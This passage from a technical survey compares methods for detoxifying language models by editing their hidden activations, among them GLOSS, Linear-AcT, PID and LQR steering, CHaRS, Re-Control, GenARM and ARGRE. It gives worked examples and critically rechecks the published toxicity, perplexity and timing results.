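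1. For each layer, compute the centred differences between MLP outputs for toxic and non-toxic texts, and keep the top singular vectors as candidates.
2. For each candidate, list the m tokens it promotes most. Its score is the share of them that appear on a list of bad words.
3. Keep the candidates that score well above average, and use principal component analysis, a close relative of the SVD, to summarise them in a few directions.
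4. Project those directions out of the MLP output matrices in a range of layers, such as 15 to 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The final subspace has between 5 and 14 dimensions in the six models tested, less than 0.5% of the hidden state's dimensions. GLOSS needs more data than ProFS did on GPT-2. On Qwen3-8B, toxicity fell from 0.452 to 0.428 with 50 pairs and to 0.253 with 500.

Duan and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that layers share toxic directions. First, they averaged the activations for 1,000 harmless Wikipedia sentences at each layer of Qwen3-0.6B, added 100 times the toxic direction from layer 20, and looked up the top tokens. In both the first and last layers, ordinary tokens gave way to swear words. With U as the output matrix, x as the average activation and d as the toxic direction, though, this lookup computes

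U(x + 100d) = Ux + 100·Ud

If 100d is much longer than x, it dominates and the swear words appear whatever the layer does. The test therefore shows little about whether the layers use the same direction.

The cosine similarities are more informative. The top directions of layers 20 and 21 in Qwen3-0.6B are nearly identical, as are those of layers 13 and 14 in GPT-2 Medium. Other pairs of layers are less similar. Duan and colleagues interpret this lower similarity as a sign of several distinct toxic directions, but noise would also produce it. The evidence for a shared toxic direction is stronger between neighbouring layers than across the whole model.

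### Controls for GLOSS

Two further experiments test whether GLOSS removes the right directions. In one, Duan and colleagues removed a random subspace of the same size as the toxic one and at right angles to it. In the other, they skipped the bad-word ranking. The table gives average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Edit | Qwen3-8B toxicity | Qwen3-8B perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B perplexity |
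|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 10.6 | 0.427 | 9.7 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 11.4 | 0.245 | 11.2 |
| GLOSS without ranking | 0.298 | 15.2 | 0.305 | 12.5 |
| Random subspace | 0.462 | 13.8 | 0.413 | 12.6 |

Removing random directions left toxicity almost unchanged on all six models, which is good evidence that GLOSS finds directions that matter for toxicity. EigenShift lacked such a control. It is harder to explain why removing random directions raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity by 30%. Eight random directions out of 4,096 hold on average 0.2% of a vector's squared length, so removing them should barely affect the model.

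Ranking helped on every model, but GLOSS without it still achieved 67% to 90% of the full method's reduction in toxicity. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the contrast pairs and pooling directions across layers. On Qwen3-8B, ranking mattered more for fluency.

### What a bad-word list can miss

A direction scores highly in GLOSS only if it promotes words on the list of toxic words. Veiled hostility and condescension use ordinary words, so a direction for either could score zero. The SVD can also return a direction with either sign, and the formula scores only the sign returned, so it could reject a toxic direction whose sign was flipped.

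The list can also include neutral content. One of the two most toxic directions that GLOSS found in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "male" and "female" alongside words for sexual violence, and one in GPT-J promotes "album" and "albums".

Duan and colleagues reply that the list is used only to rank directions, and that any other toxicity signal could replace it, such as a classifier's scores or indicators of implicit bias. They haven't tested this. A classifier scores text, so someone would first have to turn each direction into text, perhaps by steering a model along it. A better ranking also wouldn't help if the right direction isn't among the candidates. If the contrast pairs contain mostly obscenities, the candidates may not include a direction for veiled hostility.

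### Editing the last hidden state

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, build their subspace from gradients instead of contrast pairs. They have the model continue 2,000 toxic prompts, score each continuation with a classifier, and then remove one token at a time. A token counts as toxic if removing it lowers the score by at least 0.5. For each toxic token y, they compute how the final hidden state would have to change to make y more likely. Leaving out any rescaling before the output layer, that gradient is

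g = e_y − Σ_v p_v e_v

where e_v is the output vector of token v and p_v its probability. An SVD of these gradients, each scaled to length 1, gives the toxic subspace, and during generation the program replaces the last hidden state h by h − βPh. The strength β is at most 1.

Singh and colleagues criticise earlier methods for tying toxicity to individual words, but their own method still builds its gradients from the output vectors of individual words, although the context determines which occurrences count. If a continuation is hostile throughout, removing any one token may not lower the score by 0.5, and the method would then learn nothing from that continuation.

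The edit was tested alone and on top of two other methods. Each table cell gives toxicity on the challenge subset of RealToxicityPrompts, then perplexity on Wikipedia text. Mistral-7B-SFT is a version of Mistral-7B tuned on example conversations.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-SFT | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 50.4%, 7.7 | 39.3%, 9.0 | 50.9%, 13.4 |
| Last-layer projection | 31.4%, 9.2 | 25.9%, 12.2 | 36.2%, 15.3 |
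| ProFS | 34.8%, 8.9 | 28.7%, 10.5 | 42.3%, 16.0 |
| ProFS + projection | 29.7%, 9.2 | 26.2%, 10.8 | 34.0%, 17.5 |
| EigenShift | 34.6%, 11.6 | 24.6%, 13.2 | 44.8%, 25.5 |
| EigenShift + projection | 28.3%, 11.7 | 21.2%, 13.5 | 38.4%, 27.7 |

Adding the projection to ProFS reduced toxicity on all three models but slightly raised perplexity on the two Mistral models. ProFS seems to leave some toxic content that a last-layer edit can remove. On Mistral-7B-SFT, the combination did not reduce toxicity more than the projection alone, but it raised perplexity less. Average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tests hardly changed.

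On GPT-2 Medium, the projection did almost nothing (54.3% before, 53.9% after). Singh and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of small models, but there is a simpler explanation. They remove 1,024 directions from every model. That is a quarter of the hidden state in Mistral-7B and GPT-J, but GPT-2 Medium's hidden state has only 1,024 coordinates. There, P equals I, and with β = 0.1 the edit becomes

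h − 0.1h = 0.9h

This shrinks every token score by a tenth, so their order doesn't change. The result therefore doesn't show that the method fails on small models. In the same tests, ProFS cut GPT-2 Medium's toxicity to 24.5% by removing two directions per layer.

### The cost of a permanent projection

ProFS and GLOSS edit the model permanently, so they add nothing to the running time. Singh and colleagues apply their edit during generation, which adds about 3% to Mistral-7B's time per token. Developers could avoid this increase by storing U − βUP as a new output matrix, because U(h − βPh) = (U − βUP)h.

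A permanent projection also acts on every input, including those where the model needs the deleted content. Duan and colleagues gave six models the opening of an assault report, in which a woman says that a man "shoved his hand". Five of the models described him groping her before the GLOSS edit, and five described him reaching for a phone, wallet or purse after it, which lowered the toxicity scores. Neither continuation is incorrect, because the sentence is invented, but a model that turns sexual assault into theft would summarise court cases poorly. The ProFS paper gives more reassuring examples, in which an edited Mistral-7B explained the history of a swear word and why slurs hurt people. Neither paper measures how often edited models retain such knowledge.

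A projection applied during generation can be conditional, unlike a permanent edit. In a version Singh and colleagues tested on Mistral-7B, a classifier turns on the projection only when the next token is likely to be toxic. Toxicity fell to 28.6%, compared with 31.4% for the constant edit, and perplexity was 8.6, compared with 9.2. The conditional edit was better on both measures, but it was also stronger when active, so the two settings aren't exactly matched.

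## Transporting toxic activations to non-toxic ones

A mean shift moves the average toxic activation onto the average non-toxic one but leaves the spread unchanged. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) found that neurons in Gemma-2-2B have activations with different spreads on toxic and non-toxic sentences. Shifting the activations of such a neuron can produce values that later layers rarely receive. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore try to match the whole distribution using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

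### Optimal transport in one dimension

Suppose a neuron takes n values on toxic texts and n values on non-toxic texts. A transport map sends each toxic value to a different non-toxic one, and the optimal map has the smallest total squared distance. For single numbers, this map preserves order, so the smallest toxic value goes to the smallest non-toxic value, and so on. To see why, take a₁ < a₂ and b₁ < b₂. Crossing the assignments instead of keeping the order adds

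(a₁ − b₂)² + (a₂ − b₁)² − (a₁ − b₁)² − (a₂ − b₂)² = 2(a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁)

to the total, which is always positive. For continuous distributions, the optimal map sends a toxic value to the non-toxic value with the same share of its distribution below it.

If both distributions are bell curves, that share depends only on how many standard deviations a value lies from its mean. With m_a and σ_a as the toxic mean and standard deviation, and m_b and σ_b as the non-toxic ones, the map T must satisfy

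(T(a) − m_b)/σ_b = (a − m_a)/σ_a

which gives

T(a) = m_b + (σ_b/σ_a)(a − m_a)

When the toxic and non-toxic activations have equal standard deviations, T only shifts the mean. In the invented example below, toxic activations have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and non-toxic ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so T(a) = 1 + (a − 3)/2.

| Toxic activation | After transport | After mean shift |
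|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |

An activation of 5 is one standard deviation above the toxic mean, and transport moves it to 2, one standard deviation above the non-toxic mean. The mean shift moves the same activation to 3, two standard deviations above the non-toxic mean. It moves an activation of 7 to 5, a value this neuron would almost never take on non-toxic text.

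### Linear-AcT

Linear-AcT, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, fits a map T(a) = ωa + β for every neuron in the chosen layers. It sorts the toxic and non-toxic activations, pairs them by rank and fits a straight line by least squares. For large samples from two bell curves, the slope ω approaches σ_b/σ_a. Because sorting does the pairing, the method needs no contrast pairs. A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each activation moves:

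a′ = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At λ = 0.5, the activation of 5 in the example moves to 3.5. Mean-AcT is the same method with ω fixed at 1, which makes it a difference-of-means edit. AurA also fits the formula, with β = 0.

For detoxification, Linear-AcT edits only activations within the range observed in toxic calibration texts. If that range ended at 7, the method would edit an activation of 7 but leave 7.1 unchanged. The calibration values are averages over all tokens in a sentence, and activations at single tokens probably vary more than these averages, so the method may skip some of the most extreme activations.

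The layers have to be fitted in order, because every edit changes the input to later layers. Suppose layer 2 passes on the activation from layer 1 unchanged, and a mean shift in layer 1 has lowered the toxic mean from 3 to the non-toxic mean of 1. A shift computed for layer 2 from unedited activations would subtract another 2 and overshoot to −1, while a shift computed after the edit to layer 1 would be zero. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit the first layer, rerun the model with that edit in place, fit the second layer, and so on.

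In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared fitting with and without this order. With Mean-AcT, fitting in order lowered toxicity from 1.12% to 0.68% on Gemma-2-2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% on LLaMA-3-8B. With Linear-AcT, toxicity rose from 0.95% to 1.00% on Gemma-2-2B and fell from 1.87% to 1.68% on LLaMA-3-8B. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose slightly in all four cases, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger edit.

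In the original 2024 experiments, the models continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A RoBERTa classifier and an instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B each judged the continuations.

| Model and method | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (LLaMA judge) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, no edit | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| ITI | 0.74% | 5.36% | 14.90 | 52.6% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 4.10% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
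| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 4.14% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, no edit | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| ITI | 1.60% | 6.53% | 9.48 | 64.7% |
| Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 5.60% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 6.68% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

In its headline results, Linear-AcT reduced toxicity by factors of 7.5 and 4.3, which was strong for 2024. When measured with the LLaMA judge, the factors were only 3.2 and 2.2. Mean-AcT did about as well on both models, so matching the spread had no visible benefit for toxicity. Matching the spread did seem to matter when Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma-2-2B write about a chosen concept. There, Linear-AcT worked best near λ = 1, as the theory predicts, while Mean-AcT needed about 2.5. For toxicity, both methods worked best at λ = 1, whereas ITI needed a strength of 8 on Gemma and 3 on LLaMA.

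Fitting the maps in order lets later maps adapt to earlier ones, but not the other way round. *LinEAS* (2025) instead trains the maps of all layers together. At each layer, its training loss measures the distance between the edited toxic activations and the non-toxic ones, again by comparing sorted values. Training reduces these distances jointly, so an early map can change if it causes a mismatch at a later layer. This takes longer than Linear-AcT, which calculates each map directly from a formula.

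### Layers as steps of a controller

Nguyen and colleagues treat the layers as time steps of a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a common feedback rule in industrial automation. Let r(k) be the non-toxic mean minus the toxic mean at layer k, measured with the earlier layers already edited. PID steering adds the vector

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

where the sum runs over the layers before k, and the three K's are fixed numbers called gains. Mean-AcT uses only the first term.

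Nguyen and colleagues argue that the first term alone never removes the whole difference. In one dimension, suppose each layer multiplies the remaining difference by A and adds a new difference w, so that r(k+1) = A(r(k) − u(k)) + w. If u(k) = K_p r(k), the difference settles at

r = w / (1 − A(1 − K_p))

Even with full correction (K_p = 1), r equals w, because each layer recreates what the edit has just removed. The sum in the second term can keep u at w/A when r is zero, which cancels the new difference in advance. The third term limits overshooting. This argument assumes many layers and a steady w, but real models have a limited number of layers, and w can vary between them.

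In tests with the same prompts and scorers that Rodríguez and colleagues used, PID steering lowered the classifier's toxicity rate from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma-2-2B, a factor of 8.2, and from 5.80% to 0.72% on LLaMA-3-8B. Nguyen and colleagues claim similar reductions under the LLaMA judge, but those rates fell by factors of only 4.6 on Gemma (from 13.42% to 2.90%) and 3.4 on LLaMA-3-8B (from 15.00% to 4.36%). Wikipedia perplexity rose from 13.98 to 15.22 on Gemma and from 9.06 to 9.56 on LLaMA-3-8B, while MMLU accuracy fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points, respectively. Mean-AcT had already reached 0.54% on Gemma in the 2024 experiments, so PID steering's gain over it on that model is small.

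The feedback in PID steering comes only from calibration texts. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) point out in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that the method adds the same vectors during generation, whatever the model is writing. Their method, A-LQR, is based on the linear quadratic regulator, a classical control method that keeps a system close to a target while limiting the size of the interventions.

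1. At each layer, compute v, the difference of means scaled to length 1 and pointing from toxic to non-toxic. Set a target β for how far a hidden state should lie along v.
2. Compute each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output.
3. Working backwards from the last layer, use these matrices to find a gain matrix K for each layer. The solution minimises a total cost that penalises both distance from the targets and the size of the edits.
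4. During generation, add u = (β − v·h)Kv to the last token's hidden state h.

If β = 2, a state with v·h = −3 is pushed five times as far as a state with v·h = 1, and a state at 2 doesn't move. A state at 4 is pushed back towards the toxic side. Since Kv is a fixed vector, only the strength and sign of the edit depend on the text.

A-LQR uses the same Jacobians for every text, so it works best if a layer responds similarly to different inputs. On Gemma-2-2B, a similarity score for Jacobians from different texts (1 is a perfect match) was about 0.8 in the early and late layers. In the middle layers, it was only about 0.5, even for related prompts.

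Skifstad and colleagues also retested earlier methods in five runs of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, scoring toxicity with a RoBERTa classifier. The perplexities below measure how well Mistral-7B predicts the generated text. S-PID, their own variant of PID, responds to the current hidden state.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B toxicity | Perplexity | LLaMA-3-8B toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
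| No edit | 4.16% | 8.95 | 5.14% | 6.74 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50% | 8.70 | 0.72% | 7.92 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.92% | 8.77 | 1.04% | 7.46 |
| PID steering | 0.86% | 8.20 | 0.70% | 7.59 |
| S-PID | 0.80% | 11.68 | 0.66% | 8.10 |
| A-LQR | 0.18% | 12.26 | 0.12% | 8.35 |

PID steering did worse than Mean-AcT on Gemma and about equally well on LLaMA, so its advantage in the earlier paper didn't carry over. A-LQR had by far the lowest toxicity, and MMLU accuracy changed by only about a point on either model. But it raised the perplexity of Gemma's text by 37%, and the table doesn't show how toxic the other methods' output would be with the same increase in perplexity. S-PID is a fairer comparison because its perplexities are close to A-LQR's. S-PID's toxicity was four to five times higher than A-LQR's, which suggests that using the Jacobians helps.

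The size of A-LQR's reduction is less certain. Skifstad and colleagues claim that it cuts toxicity by factors of about 30 to over 50, but their main results show factors of 17 to 43 across four models. A few texts can change these factors considerably, since a toxicity rate of 0.12% is only six of 5,000 continuations. In a separate test on Jigsaw comments, directions computed from RealToxicityPrompts lowered LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity from 7.18% to 0.24%, so the effect isn't limited to one set of prompts.

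### Neurons that act together

Linear-AcT treats neurons as independent, so it can completely miss a difference between toxic and non-toxic states. Suppose half of the toxic states are at (0, 0) and half at (3, 1), while half of the non-toxic states are at (0, 1) and half at (3, 0). The two groups have no states in common, but in both, the first neuron takes the values 0 and 3 equally often, and the second takes 0 and 1 equally often. The map for each neuron therefore leaves its input unchanged. A mean shift also changes nothing, because both groups average (1.5, 0.5).

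Optimal transport also has a formula for bell curves in many dimensions, but it needs the covariance of every pair of neurons. For a hidden state with 4,096 neurons, that means estimating about 8.4 million numbers, usually from a few hundred texts.

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, avoid this by dividing whole hidden states into clusters. Their method, CHaRS, finds toxic cluster centres aᵢ and non-toxic centres bⱼ. It then uses optimal transport to match the clusters, with a smoothing term that lets one cluster have several partners. The result is a table of weights Pᵢⱼ. The edit is

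h′ = h + α Σ wᵢⱼ(bⱼ − aᵢ)

where α is the strength and wᵢⱼ is proportional to Pᵢⱼ · exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖²/2σ²), scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. Toxic clusters near h therefore count more.

In the example, the optimal matching pairs (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (3, 1) with (3, 0). CHaRS sets the width σ from the median squared distance between h and the toxic centres. For a state at (0, 0), that median is 5, and if σ² equals it, the distant cluster still gets 27% of the weight. At α = 1, the state then moves to about (0, 0.46), roughly halfway to its target. So CHaRS can find a difference that Linear-AcT misses, but it blends the shifts of several clusters instead of choosing one.

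Abdullaev and colleagues compared it with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, fitting the layers in order for both methods. They scored the outputs separately with a RoBERTa classifier and the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B.

| Model and method | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (LLaMA judge) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, no edit | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
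| Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
| CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, no edit | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no edit | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS had lower toxicity on all three models according to both scorers. Abdullaev and colleagues state that it doesn't reduce general ability relative to Linear-AcT, but Wikipedia perplexity was higher and MMLU accuracy lower on every model. These differences are small, but they leave open whether CHaRS targets toxicity better or just changes the activations more strongly. CHaRS assumes that matched clusters have the same spread. Dropping this assumption didn't improve results, possibly because there were too few texts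 to estimate each cluster's spread. Together with Mean-AcT's results, this suggests that matching spreads matters less for toxicity than the original theory implied.

### When the input is harmless

Like a constant shift, a transport map also moves activations that are already harmless. In the bell-curve example, the harmless activations have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and applying T(a) = 1 + (a − 3)/2 gives them mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A mean shift would move their mean further, to −1, but leave their standard deviation at 1.

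CHaRS still edits harmless states, even though its edit depends on the input. Its weights always add up to 1, so a harmless state far from every toxic cluster still gets a weighted average of the shifts. A-LQR handles this better because its edit shrinks as a state approaches the target, but it still edits harmless states that fall short of the target.

A per-input strength, as in DSAS, addresses the problem directly. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues built a version that learns this strength together with the LinEAS maps. When they trained it only to make toxic activations look non-toxic, the strength came out close to 1 for every input, which is effectively plain LinEAS. Nothing in that objective discouraged edits to harmless text, so they added a penalty for changing its activations. This penalty doesn't need to compare distributions, because the correct output for each harmless text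 is its own unedited activation.

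## Editing guided by a learned toxicity score

The gate in DSAS changes the strength of an edit, but the direction comes from another method. A learned toxicity score can set both. This function takes a hidden state and returns a number for how toxic the text is or is about to become. Its value determines how much to correct the current token, and its gradient shows which change to the hidden state would lower the score fastest. For example, the edit might be large after "My neighbour is a complete" but unnecessary after "My neighbour is".

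PPLM already worked this way in 2019, but computing each gradient required a pass through the language model. Later methods attach a small network to the last hidden state, so each gradient takes little computation.

### Reward models

These scores come from work on reward models, which developers use to tune chatbots. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y) that should be higher for better responses. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that turns the last hidden state into a single number. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which a judge preferred one (y⁺) to the other (y⁻). For detoxification, y⁺ is the non-toxic text. The pairwise loss is

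loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss is 0.69 when both responses score the same, 0.13 when y⁺ scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when y⁺ scores 2 points lower. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same model.

A reward model normally rates finished responses, but an edit has to be made while the text is incomplete. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, point out that a reward model trained only on full sequences can lead to poor choices on partial ones. One remedy is to continue the text from each candidate token and rate the results. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, timed a method that continues the text by 20 tokens for each of ten candidates. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it took 131 seconds to write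 128 tokens. Their own method, which scores tokens directly, took 7 seconds.

### Re-Control

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (2024), Kong, Wang and colleagues trained a value function V, a network of two or three layers that predicts the final reward from the current hidden state. They had a language model respond to many prompts, recorded its hidden states during generation, and scored the finished responses with a reward model. They then trained V(hₜ) to match V(hₜ₊₁), and V at the last token to match the reward, so that the final reward also informs the predictions at earlier tokens. If half the continuations from some state earn a reward of 1 and half earn −1, V should settle near 0 there.

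During generation, their method, Re-Control, starts with a correction u = 0 and repeats

u ← u + α∇V(h + u)

before the model picks its next token from h + u. Only the small step size α and the limited number of steps keep the edited state close to the original.

Kong and colleagues tested general helpfulness and harmlessness rather than toxicity. With the chatbot Vicuna-7B, GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer for 57.6% of prompts without editing and 75.6% with Re-Control. Editing with a fixed vector taken from a linear predictor of the reward gave 64.3%. Re-Control also beat the fixed vector by 5 to 14 points in the three other combinations of model and dataset. This is fair evidence that adapting the edit to each token helps.

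Re-Control is, if anything, less flexible than methods that change token probabilities, although its paper suggests that changing activations is more flexible. It edits only the last hidden state, so the edit affects the text only through the token scores, as in DAPI. A method that works on token probabilities can change every score independently, but the correction u cannot, because it has far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens.

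Taking more editing steps can raise the reward while making the text worse. As Kong and colleagues increased the number of steps, the average reward rose, fell and rose again, while diversity and coherence dropped almost to zero because the text had become repetitive and unrelated to the prompt. GPT-4's preference for the edited answers also declined when the method ran for too long. This problem is called reward over-optimisation, and it is a risk for any edit that aims to increase a learned score.

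Re-Control also needs a lot of data. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) reports that one of Re-Control's value functions used 349,000 prompts. The method in that paper tries random changes to the last hidden state and weights them by the reward of the resulting text, without using a value function. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps Re-Control's value network and adds training losses that use the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses.

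### GenARM

Xu and colleagues' method, GenARM, makes the reward a sum over tokens:

r(x, y) = Σ log π_r(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π_r is a second language model, trained with the pairwise loss on these sums. It learns to give a higher probability to tokens that are typical of preferred responses. GenARM then picks the next token with a probability proportional to

π_base · π_r^(1/β)

where π_base is the unedited model's probability and β sets the strength. Suppose only two words are possible, and the base model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 and "stranger" 0.4, while π_r gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At β = 1 the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the chance of "idiot" falls to 14%.

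GenARM is the strongest competitor in the tests described below, although it doesn't edit hidden states. Its reward model works from text, so a small reward model can guide a much larger language model. Xu and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to guide a language model with 70 billion. A score computed from hidden states works only with the language model it was trained on.

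### ARGRE step by step

Xiao and colleagues' ARGRE (Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing) combines a token-level score with a fixed direction and uses only last-layer hidden states.

1. For each contrast pair, subtract the toxic text's hidden state at its last token from that of the non-toxic text. The first principal component of these differences, a vector d of length 1, is the non-toxic direction.
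2. Match the tokens of the two texts by position. For each match, with hidden states h⁺ (non-toxic) and h⁻ (toxic), create seven states in between: h_λ = h⁺ + (λ/8)·(d·(h⁻ − h⁺))·d, for λ = 1 to 7.
3. Train a two-layer network θ that gives each token's hidden state a score. The score of a text is the sum over its tokens. The pairwise loss compares neighbours in the chain h⁺, h₁, …, h₇, h⁻, so each contrast pair yields eight training pairs.
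4. During generation, compare θ(h) with r̄, the average score of non-toxic tokens. If θ(h) is lower, replace h by h + (r̄ − θ(h))·d.
5. Take five gradient steps, h ← h + 0.5·∇θ(h).

Step 1 makes most sense if the program doesn't subtract the average difference first, as in ProFS.

The interpolation in step 2 moves only along d. For example, with d = (1, 0), h⁺ = (3, 1), h⁻ = (−3, 5) and two intermediate states instead of seven, the chain is (3, 1), (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−3, 5). Only the last step changes the second coordinate. With seven intermediate states, seven of the eight training pairs differ only along d, so the network mostly learns that moving along d is good. If d partly represents formality, the score will also partly represent formality.

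To see the edit itself, let θ(h) = 0.4h₁ + 0.2h₂ and r̄ = 1, with the same d. (The real θ isn't linear, so its gradient changes from state to state.)

| | Toxic token | Mildly toxic token | Harmless token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (−3, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Score | −1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Shortfall from r̄ | 2.0 | 0.6 | None |
| After the shift | (−1, 1) | (1.1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| After five gradient steps | (0, 1.5) | (2.1, 1.5) | (4, 1.5) |
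| Final score | 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.9 |

The shift moves the toxic token more than three times as far as the mildly toxic one. The toxic token still ends below the average, because one unit along d raises this θ by only 0.4. The shift would close the gap exactly if θ rose by 1 per unit. The gradient steps can also change the second coordinate, which the shift does not change. As written, the formulas apply to every token, so even the harmless one moves.

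### What each part contributes

Xiao and colleagues gave every method 2,000 of the Wikitext-2 pairs described earlier. They ran the edited models on the challenge subset of RealToxicityPrompts, scored the output with Detoxify and averaged three runs. Across eight models, ARGRE lowered toxicity by 62% on average, compared with 43% for GenARM, 28% for ProFS and 26% for Re-Control. The paper presents the 62% as a maximum, but it is the mean. The limit of 2,000 pairs may have weakened Re-Control's results, because that is very little data for a value function.

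They then varied the parts of ARGRE on LLaMA-7B. Perplexity here is the unedited model's perplexity on the generated text.

| Version | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.27% | 6.97 |
| Shift only | 19.49% | 11.60 |
| Shift and gradient steps (standard ARGRE) | 18.06% | 12.36 |
| Gradient steps twice as large | 17.58% | 12.66 |
| Standard, with 100 annotations | 22.19% | – |
| Standard, without interpolation | About 26.6% | – |
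| GenARM | 23.86% | 14.76 |
| Re-Control | 32.52% | 16.58 |

The shift along d accounts for 94% of the reduction. The gradient steps, which ARGRE shares with Re-Control, add only 1.4 points. ARGRE also did better with 100 annotations than GenARM did with 2,000, so it needs little data.

Without interpolation, ARGRE does worse than GenARM. Adding one state between each pair puts it ahead again, and going from seven to fifteen gains only another 0.24 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the intermediate states help the network measure toxicity more precisely. A simpler possibility is that training on interpolated pairs, which differ only along d, makes θ steeper in that direction. Toxic tokens would then score further below the average and get a larger shift, which would lower toxicity even if the score were no more accurate.

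The ablations also don't test a shift of the same strength along d for every token. The method's main claim is that the learned score improves on the direction alone, and this control would measure by how much. Re-Control outperformed a fixed vector, which suggests that a learned score helps, but that test used a different score and a different direction.

"Detoxify" can also mean making a model refuse harmful requests, and ARGRE helps with this too. Trained on 128 pairs of harmful and benign examples, it raised the share of 700 jailbreak prompts that Mistral-7B refused from 45.1% to 73.0%, compared with 68.4% for GenARM. The test counts only refusals, so it doesn't show whether the edited model also refuses harmless requests.

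### Running time and side effects

Xiao and colleagues timed the methods on LLaMA-30B, the largest model they tested. The other columns give average changes across models. The change in accuracy is in points and covers seven question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Method | Seconds for 128 tokens | Perplexity of generated text | Wikipedia perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.14 | – | – | – |
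| ProFS | 8.18 | +5.70 | +2.20 | −2.40 |
| ARGRE, shift only | 8.20 | +4.94 | +0.47 | +0.04 |
| ARGRE | 9.30 | +5.67 | +0.52 | +0.06 |
| GenARM | 18.94 | +8.53 | +0.95 | −0.14 |
| Re-Control | 58.69 | +8.81 | +0.66 | −0.07 |

ARGRE adds 14% to the running time, nearly all of it from the gradient steps. GenARM more than doubles the time, and Re-Control multiplies it by seven. (The paper reports a 47.58% time saving relative to GenARM, but these numbers give 51%.) Re-Control is slow because it takes about 200 gradient steps. If it takes them at every token, each step lasts about 2 milliseconds, compared with 1.7 for ARGRE, so the gap between the two methods comes almost entirely from the number of steps. Batching also reduces Re-Control's overhead. When Kong and colleagues processed 32 prompts at once, it took only 42% longer than the unedited Vicuna-7B.

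The version without gradient steps looks like the better choice in practice, since it reduces toxicity nearly as much as the version with them and runs almost as fast as the unedited model.

ARGRE raised the perplexity of the generated text from 7.3 to 13.0 on average, or by 77%, although the accuracy results suggest no loss of capability. Some increase is inevitable when a model stops producing the abusive continuation to which it would have assigned the highest probability. A rise this large could also mean that the text became awkward, but there were no human ratings of fluency to distinguish between these explanations.

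The Wikipedia test is especially favourable to ARGRE. Conditional edits tend to pass it anyway, and the non-toxic half of ARGRE's calibration data came from Wikitext-2, the same collection as the test text. The threshold r̄ is therefore the average score of Wikipedia prose. Casual but harmless writing might well score below it and be shifted unnecessarily. A test on harmless conversations would show whether this happens.

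### Measuring toxicity instead of predicting it

A learned score predicts the toxicity of text that the model hasn't written yet. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) instead directly measure the toxicity of text after the model writes it. Their method, TIDE (Test-Time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings), edits the input embeddings, which are the vectors that the model looks up for the prompt's tokens before the first layer. It requires no training or contrast pairs.

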